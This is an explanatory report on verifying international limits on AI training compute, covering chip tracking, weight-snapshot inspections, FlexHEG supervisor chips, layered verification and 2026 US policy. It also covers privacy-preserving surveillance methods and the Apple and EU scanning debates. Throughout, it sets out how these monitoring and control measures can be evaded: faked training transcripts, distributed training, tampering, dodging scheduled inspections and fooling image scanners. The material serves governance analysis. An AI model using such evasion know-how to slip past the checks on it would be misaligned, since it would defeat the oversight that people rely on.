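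On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips if there are ten million, the number Shavit assumed for a few years after he wrote. The article also reports that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

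Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,300 square kilometres. This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, except near a border such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia. It is not enough to identify the building.

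It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped responding, because it may be broken, switched off or being smuggled. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips did not respond on a given day, somebody would have to investigate 1,000 of them. The planned physical inspections could help most with these cases.

Smuggling is a serious problem for any limit on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. At $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, slightly more than the example run needs. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses its tracking tool, according to the same article, so enrolment alone doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the customer's company knows where its chips are.

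### Checking what a chip has trained

Even a perfect location check can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Shavit's scheme tries to do so by using the model's weights, the numbers that change as the model learns, as evidence. It works roughly as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, while the chip records a hash, a short fingerprint that would be different for almost any other set of weights.
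2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The owner supplies the transcript that matches each hash. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few short segments of the training and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones.
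5. The same computer checks whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much compute or producing a model that did too well on a test of dangerous abilities.

Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot, so they don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country owns a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 32,000 will have at least one after a month. A random sample of about 75 chips from the million then has a 90 per cent chance of including one with a snapshot from the run. But snapshots from before the run passed the limit aren't incriminating, because the owner could have stopped in time. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, although inspectors can compensate by setting a lower threshold.

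Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide and have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At 200 chips a year, the same monitoring would require about 1,160 inspectors, which is still a modest number for a global treaty.

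Step 4 is the least mature. Researchers had proposed repeating segments of training to prove who had created a model, but others later found ways to fake transcripts that passed the test. Shavit's version of the problem is harder because the cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than on the original run. Hardware noise also prevents exact repetition of the training, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret and that owners could commit to their training data in advance. He leaves finding a secure method as an open problem.

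Scientists also use AI chips for tasks such as climate modelling, which leaves another gap. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these tasks from AI training, and he accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody finds one. If a country with a million chips could exempt 10 per cent of them, the exempt chips would be enough for three of the example runs at once.

### A supervisor for each chip

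Shavit's inspectors find violations after they have happened, whereas flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to prevent them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that contains the AI chip and a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations and stop the chip when it reached an agreed limit. It could also check the size of a dataset or the design of a model, or block the chip from running without a licence. It would then give outsiders proof that the chip had followed the rules, without revealing the owner's data.

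The technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers both new chips with the supervisor built in and additions to existing chips. One of its designs uses the part that connects a chip to its network. This is a good place for a control because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The supervisor could stop a chip from contributing to a large run by cutting it off from the others, even if the chip could still work alone.

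If it worked, FlexHEG would largely solve the three-day breakout problem, because the chips would not start the run. It would also be much more intrusive than an inspection, since a device that can stop a forbidden run may also be able to stop a permitted one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called the modules conceptual in 2025. It recommended developing simpler controls in parallel, such as chips that need a periodic licence to keep running, or that can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips.

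### Inspectors, sensors and informants

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose most demanding level combines short-notice inspections with hardware checks, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that level said it was "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

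Inspectors can do some of their work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies video inspections, including walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, as relatively established. An inspector who sees 32,000 chips in the right building can tell that nobody has smuggled them, but not what they are computing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose combining several kinds of evidence. Their working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the uses of compute a country declares follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers:

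| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most detailed view of what it does | Unsolved technical problems, and the supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
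| Whistleblower programmes | Fairly simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

Several layers of verification are more useful if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of the six layers independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all of them less than 2 per cent of the time. But a device attached to a declared chip cannot detect a secret site full of unregistered chips. If only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence could detect the site, the cheater would escape 12.5 per cent of the time.

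Whistleblowers are more useful when a project needs many people. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 87 per cent. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10 per cent. Where informants expect the state to punish their families, each person's chance might be 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a report from a group of 200 would be only 18 per cent. A treaty that relied heavily on informants would therefore monitor open societies better than closed ones.

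Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think cheaters will be able to get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the systems.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of each chip or server. Inspectors could compare the resulting record with the owner's account of what the cluster did. Two rivals would have far fewer devices to examine together this way, but the method doesn't address undeclared compute.

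### How coverage erodes

All these methods work best when a dangerous model needs a lot of compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the example run needs about 1,200 chips after three years instead of 32,000. If it falls sixfold a year, it needs about 150. Inspectors would have to examine many more chips to find the smaller run:

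| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Chips after three years | Sample needed from a million chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 600 |
| Threefold | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Sixfold | 5,400 | 890 | 150 | 16,000 |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier sample of 75 chips. The table also assumes that chips don't get faster. If their speed doubled over the three years, the number needed would halve again, to about 600 or 75. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 150 chips draw about 210 kilowatts, which is no longer enough to stand out. A project that small would also need fewer staff, so fewer people could report it.

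Estimates of the actual rate vary. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated, from language models released up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. At the slow end of this range, the example run would still need about 5,400 chips after three years, and at the fast end about 220. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the fall was about fourfold a year. Neither estimate includes the models of 2026, so assuming sixfold is pessimistic but not absurd.

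Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit every year. To keep restricting the same ability, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. Inspectors would then have to check many more ordinary projects. Baker and colleagues designed their system for runs on thousands of chips over several months, so the example run would fall outside its scope within three years at either rate.

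Shavit replies that the greatest concern may be models near the frontier, to which society has had the least time to adapt, and that these will probably continue to need large, detectable training runs. This is a good argument for using compute limits to slow the arrival of new abilities, but such limits don't help with an ability that is still catastrophic once it is old and cheap to train.

The alternative is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to cover compute, algorithms and data together, because progress in one can offset limits on another. It lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Research that needs large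 experiments would leave much the same traces as training. To detect research that needs only a few chips, inspectors would have to rely on people and documents, and the research would look very similar to ordinary computer science.

### Scattered chips and finished models

A developer might also divide a large run among many small sites. The 32,000 chips could occupy 32 buildings, each holding 1,000 chips and needing only about 1.4 megawatts. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips have to exchange data after every small step. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, that let separate groups of chips communicate 500 times less often without losing performance in their tests.

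Those tests used small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in several countries. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 as many as the example run. Training at the largest scale is a much harder engineering problem, but if compute requirements fell, a cheater would not need to train at such a large scale.

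Distributed training weakens methods that look for big buildings more than it weakens a chip directory. The developer still needs 32,000 chips, and a sample drawn from the whole country is just as likely to include one of them wherever they are. A government could also make many companies contribute a few chips each, so Shavit suggests an international inspectorate could monitor all the world's chip owners as if they were one. This would take many more inspections, and he expects it to be feasible only for the largest training runs. But neither the directory nor the sample would include chips from smugglers or undeclared factories.

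Limits on training also do little to control what happens afterwards. Somebody can copy a finished model without leaving a trace and run it on consumer hardware. Shavit considers this beyond his scheme, because enforcing rules on personal computers would mean policing what people do at home. Once training ends, the developer can also use the 32,000 chips to get better answers from some models by letting them compute for longer on each question.

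Chip monitoring could still help with large deployments. A model's weights don't change while it is only answering questions, so Shavit suggests that snapshots of the weights could show which model a chip was running. Inspectors might then check that a company used its biggest data centres only for models that had passed agreed tests, though they wouldn't see a stolen copy running on a few machines in an office.

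### Secrecy, cost, tampering and trust

A developer's weights and training data may be worth billions of dollars, and a military model may also be secret. Shavit therefore proposes that owners hand over hashes first and show the underlying data only to a trusted computer with no outside connection. Owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage from selected chips and send the chips to a neutral site. Cryptography can further reduce what inspectors learn. But somebody has to build the trusted computer, and Baker and colleagues say that creating clusters both sides can physically secure is still an unsolved problem.

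At $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $139 million, so a monitoring system that added 1 per cent would cost the developer $1.4 million per run, and one that added 20 per cent would cost $28 million. Shavit thinks companies would accept the smaller cost much more easily. Taking the snapshots he proposes makes a chip pause, which may hold up thousands of others, and each saved version of a large model can take terabytes of storage. A government worried about a catastrophe might reasonably pay these costs itself, but it would still have to persuade its rival that the delay was fair to both sides.

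Tampering is harder to rule out. Security specialists generally assume that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Shavit replies that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. This defence is reasonable if inspectors visit, but a state determined to cheat could get round a system that relied on remote reports alone. The defence also doesn't cover a chip altered before the owner received it, perhaps with the manufacturer's help.

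The other side also has to worry about the manufacturer's government. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do, and software experts told Reuters that a chip can verify its location without becoming less secure. That assurance covers only location verification, and a Chinese official would also want to know that the same software couldn't collect other information or shut the chips down in a crisis.

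This worry has some better answers. Chip designers can publish the designs of their security components so that outsiders can look for backdoors, and Shavit notes that several large companies have agreed to include an open one called Caliptra. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling a chip. They also favour separate monitoring devices, vetted by both sides, that could be attached to chips one side doesn't trust. If these measures don't satisfy China, it has a strong reason to use its own chips, which an American tracking system wouldn't cover.

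The existing tools are also one-sided. Fleet Intelligence helps the United States see where exported chips go, but gives China no way to check what American companies are training at home. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms that could later support an international agreement. These tests could provide engineering experience, but the Chinese government may come to associate verification with American export controls and be less willing to accept it in a treaty.

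### Law and politics in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring some form of monitoring for exported chips. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Two months later, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave companies more ways to comply, allowing periodic inspections, certificates from an American firm that controlled the chips, or location checks through a trusted server.

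The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls that version light regulation, because it did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch and let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) adds that it extended the deadline to a year and called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so inspecting at short notice would be a cheap and important improvement.

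In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account, but its announcement on 30 November suggests that it considers at least basic tracking practical.

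In early December, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill is not yet law, but it has good prospects because Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century. If enacted, it would only help to show whether chips had been diverted, and would not limit the size of training runs.

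The Senate also passed a bill in May to reward people who report chip smuggling, which would put one of the personnel layers into practice. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, and a credible report would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill still needed House approval.

Location checks do not detect when a Chinese company rents chips in another country instead of importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November aims to stop Chinese companies from using rented clusters large enough to train advanced models. Cloud providers will have to find out who their customers are, much as DNA suppliers do. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*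 (2026).

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Evaluators inside a company could learn what it was training, which chip trackers cannot show. But companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, and evaluators in American companies would reassure China only if China trusted those evaluators.

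The US and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover human control, methods for testing advanced models and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. None of these topics is a limit on development, though shared testing methods could eventually help governments decide what to limit.

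The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting between Trump and Xi produced pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent later said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because a commander who approves every recommendation from a machine looks much the same as one who thinks about each. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation of AI, so for now there is no agreed limit for inspectors to check.

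## Monitoring that reveals only what is needed

Monitoring usually reveals more than the monitor needs to know. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees the owner's letters and medicines. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors partly because they might have learned how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him. In his 2018 talk *The Future of Surveillance*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that technology can reduce this unnecessary exposure, so that people can gain security without giving up an equal amount of privacy.

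He wanted to avoid two bad futures. In one, governments collect ever more data and use it to control people, and nobody can hold them to account. In the other, weapons become so cheap that small groups can kill huge numbers of people, and surveillance is too weak to stop them. If every measure against one danger increases the other, people who fear surveillance will block the measures that would prevent an attack. Easing the trade-off therefore helps even someone who cares about only one of the dangers.

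Garfinkel's example is a dog that sniffs for explosives. The officer opens a bag only if the dog barks. If the dog misses 5 per cent of bombs and barks at 1 per cent of harmless bags, the officer finds 95 per cent of the bombs that opening every bag would find, and spares 99 per cent of the innocent owners a search. The owners can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked. At an airport that handles 100,000 bags a day, the officer would still search about 1,000 harmless ones, and only a more accurate dog could reduce that number.

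Software could do a similar job with data. Garfinkel points out that it can pass on only the suspicious cases, blur faces before anyone looks, and keep reliable logs. Auditors can measure its error rate, which they can rarely do for an officer's hunches. Software also has no personal motive to spy, whereas staff at the National Security Agency apparently spied on ex-partners often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt". But whoever can change the program can misuse it against everyone at once, so automation makes control of the software more important.

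### Five requirements for a search

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) generalizes Garfinkel's aim. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

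Trask and colleagues explain why it is usually difficult to reveal only what is needed. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Information also comes in bundles. A driving licence shows a doorman your address when he only needs to know your age, but he wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the card. An independent overseer could prevent misuse, but would have to see everything and would therefore need oversight too.

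Suppose three items are harmless separately but together suggest that the buyer is making a weapon, and three companies each sell one of them. The police want the names of customers who have bought all three. Structured transparency has five components, which would apply to this search as follows:

| Component | What it requires in the search | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody reads another party's customer records in order to search them | The police learn what everyone buys |
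| Output privacy | The answer doesn't let the police work out anything else about the records | The police identify other customers by comparing several answers |
| Input verification | The police can check that the records are genuine | A company changes the records of its best customer |
| Output verification | Outsiders can check that the computer ran the agreed search correctly | An operator adds a name to the results |
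| Flow governance | Nobody can change the list of items, or who gets the answer, without the agreed approvals | An official adds a banned book to the list |

Output privacy is easy to overlook. Suppose the police could also ask how many customers had bought all three items. If the number rose from 12 to 13 on a day when only one person bought anything, they would know that person had bought all three. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random amount to each total, so that one person's records barely affect what anyone sees. It suits statistics, but it can't hide a name that the police are supposed to learn. In a search for plotters, output privacy can at most ensure that the police learn only those names.

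Input verification is also limited, because a digital signature can show that nobody has altered the record of a sale, but not that the company recorded every sale.

### Searching records without collecting them

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three companies have sold a customer 4, 3 and 5 kilograms of a chemical and want to know the total.

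1. Each company splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it. The first splits 4 into 17, −21 and 8. The second splits 3 into −6, 14 and −5. The third splits 5 into 9, 2 and −6.
2. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The first now holds 17, −6 and 9, the second holds −21, 14 and 2, and the third holds 8, −5 and −6.
3. Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The sums are 20, −5 and −3.
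4. These add up to 12, which is the total in kilograms.

In a real system the numbers wrap round at some large value, like the hours on a clock, so a single piece reveals nothing about the original figure. More elaborate versions can reveal whether the total is above a limit without revealing the total itself. That would also help with output privacy, because two companies that knew the total was 12 could share their sales figures, subtract them from 12 and learn what the third had sold.

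The companies can use mathematics similar to SecureDNA's to match names. Each company converts its customers' names into numbers and disguises them by raising them to a secret power. The companies then pass the lists around until each has applied its own power to all of them. The order of the powers does not affect the result, so a name on all three lists becomes the same number on each. The companies work together to unmask only these shared numbers.

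Garfinkel describes a real use for this kind of search. When somebody robs several banks, the police may collect records of every phone that made a call near each bank, which can cover tens of thousands of people. A method published in 2014 identifies only the people who appear in the records for every bank, perhaps one or two. Another, published in 2015, helps detect tax fraud by finding purchases that one company reports and the supposed seller does not. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used it.

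Both searches run a precise query on well-organized records. The High-tech Panopticon would have to recognize a bomb maker's hand movements on video, which is a much vaguer task and would take far more computation. In 2020 Trask and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software it needed for widespread use. Better tools could make the computation practical, but someone would still have to specify which signs of a plot to look for.

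### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind inspector doubts that they differ. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to you again. You can always tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

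Governments often refuse to publish their rules for choosing suspects because plotters could learn how to avoid them. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll that could weaken this excuse. An agency could commit to a rule by publishing a fingerprint of it, and show the rule itself only to a court. After each search, the agency could prove that it had used the rule matching the fingerprint. The public would know that the agency hadn't switched rules, and plotters would learn nothing useful. The proof could show that the rule was fair only if somebody had stated exactly what fairness required, and it would not show that the court was right to approve the rule.

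*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI. It suggests that small organizations could audit information they are not allowed to see. The supervisor chips in FlexHEG also depend on this kind of auditing being possible.

### Dividing a key

Shared keys prevent any one person from running a search or changing its rules. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the designers want any three of five keyholders to be able to use it. They choose a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

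y = 7 + 2x + x²

They give the holders the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can combine their points to find the curve, and so the key. Two holders can't, because for every possible starting value, a curve of this kind passes through their two points. Real keys are much longer, and the arithmetic wraps round as before. The holders can also use a key jointly without ever putting it together in one place.

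If each of the five holders has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and they are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

If one government controls all five, they are corrupt together or not at all, and the chance of misuse is 10 per cent. The government doesn't even need to control them all:

| Holders that one government controls | Chance of misuse |
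|---|---|
| One | 0.9% |
| Two | 2.8% |
| Three, four or five | 10% |

If the holders act independently, requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of misuse to one in 100,000. But any one of them could then block a search by refusing or being asleep. If each is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, a system that needs all five would fail to run 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for one that needs any three. This is a serious weakness if a plot can be carried out within a few hours.

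The key holders have to be independent in practice, not only in appearance. If a judge, a member of parliament and a civil liberties group all keep their keys on the same model of device, one flaw could expose all three keys.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

The most remarkable use of these ideas concerns nuclear weapons. Before inspectors count a dismantled warhead towards a treaty, they need to know that it isn't a fake, but its owner won't let them see the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, describes the basic idea, which works roughly like this:

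1. The inspectors have one warhead that they trust, perhaps because they picked it themselves from a deployed missile. The owner presents another object and claims that it is identical.
2. Out of the inspectors' sight, the owner exposes two films with a negative image of the warhead and seals them in boxes.
3. The inspectors decide at random which film to put behind which object, and then both sides watch as radiation passes through the objects onto the films.
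4. If everything matches, the positive image cancels the negative one and both films come out a flat grey.

An owner with a fake could prepare one film to suit it, but half the time the inspectors would put that film behind the real warhead and see a mismatch. The chance of the owner passing ten rounds this way is about 0.1 per cent. If the owner is honest, the inspectors see only grey. Both objects must be positioned exactly, because a misplaced warhead could leave part of its outline on the film.

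A team at Princeton demonstrated such a comparison in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The team used fast neutrons and, in place of film, detectors in which neutrons form bubbles in a superheated liquid. These detectors contain no electronics in which either side could hide a recorder.

Other researchers have looked for ways to check the isotopes as well as the shape, since a fake might contain the wrong kind of uranium or plutonium. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test on stand-ins for real weapons. In nuclear resonance fluorescence, gamma rays of the right energy make the nuclei of a particular isotope give off gamma rays of their own. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*,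 simulated a method that uses slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In their simulations, the method readily detected fakes and revealed nothing about the weapon's shape or isotopes.

An experiment with such neutrons protected secrets slightly less well. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) found that the method could confirm that two objects had the same isotopes and shape. The inspectors could learn at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and a filter that the owner had added to disguise it. If the combined mass were 10 kilograms, for example, they would know that the object weighed less than that. The experiment used a large research facility and tested a method for plutonium parts from dismantled weapons, not whole warheads. The researchers thought that smaller neutron sources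 could eventually be enough and that the method could become fully zero-knowledge.

The hardest remaining problem is making sure that the trusted warhead is real. If it is a fake, a match shows only that the owner has two identical fakes. Inspectors therefore have to choose it well and make sure nobody swaps it before the test. The test also does not find warheads that the owner has hidden elsewhere.

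Even so, it could ease the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspections good enough to detect cheating also reveal too much. Inspectors could become much better at recognizing fakes without learning more about the design. They would still have to visit military sites, where they might see other things worth knowing.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether somebody could design a whole surveillance system along these lines. "Provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provably" to cover both mathematical proof, where that is possible, and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

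The operators of such a system would have to prove several claims, some much harder to prove than others. They could use cryptography to show that a program had revealed only the names that met its criteria. To show that it caught nearly all plotters, they would need evidence from tests, such as the tens of thousands of imitation plots described earlier. Nobody could prove that the next government would leave the safeguards in place.

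Nielsen doesn't say who would have to accept the proof. Most voters couldn't check the mathematics, so they would have to trust experts who could. People the government dislikes would have the most reason to doubt the system, and a government-appointed panel would hardly reassure them. Foreign governments would also need convincing if the system was to cover their citizens.

He is hopeful partly because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done surprisingly little harm with what they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. This is weak evidence, because these organizations work mostly in countries with courts and a free press, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if a government got rid of both.

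His other, better reason is that there should be easy improvements nobody has tried, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. But Nielsen also says that surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computing, so competition may be hard to introduce. It might have to come from rival overseers who each gain by exposing the operator's mistakes. He leaves the design for later work.

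### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Apple came close to testing many of these ideas on the public. In August 2021 it proposed to look for images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. The plan relied on perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay the same when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe how it would have worked:

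1. Apple would add a fingerprint to its list only if child-protection organizations in two different jurisdictions had both supplied it.
2. The device would compare the list with the fingerprint of each photograph on its way to Apple's online storage. Encryption would hide the result from the device's owner, and at first from Apple too.
3. Once a device had thirty matches, Apple could see low-resolution copies of the matching pictures.
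4. Apple would run a second, secret comparison, and an employee would look at the pictures before the company reported anyone.

The threshold of thirty protects very well against accidents. If a harmless photograph had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, someone with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1 per cent chance of one false match. The chance of thirty would be practically zero if the errors were independent.

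Within 48 hours of the publication of Apple's fingerprinting code, people had deliberately made innocent pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other images. An attacker could send somebody thirty such pictures, although Apple's secret comparison and human reviewers would probably detect the false matches. Evasion is harder to prevent. Abelson and colleagues cite a study of similar scanners in which nearly invisible changes allowed 99.9 per cent of the images tested to escape detection. Scanning on the device makes evasion easier, because an attacker can take the software apart and practise on it.

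But they mainly object that the scanner would work just as well on other pictures. The child-protection organizations can't publish the images behind the list, because the images are illegal, so the public couldn't tell whether somebody had added a photograph of a protest. Requiring two jurisdictions helps only if they don't cooperate, and Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple had given in to governments before. It had moved its Chinese customers' data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

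Apple postponed the plan after the criticism and later decided to abandon it (Tsai, December 2022, linked in Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

### The European law on scanning messages

The European Union has been arguing about a broader version since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust to abuse them. The orders could have covered services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. Those services could hardly have complied without scanning messages on people's phones.

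By late November 2026, the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary regulation allows services to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. An earlier version lapsed in April 2026 because the European Parliament refused to extend it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported in July that member states had adopted the replacement.

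The two sides still disagree about whom the services may scan and what they may look for. The Parliament wants the permanent law to allow searches only of specific users, only for images that investigators already know, and only with a judge's approval. At least nine member states want to let services scan everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the member states worry that targeted searches would find less abuse than the present system.

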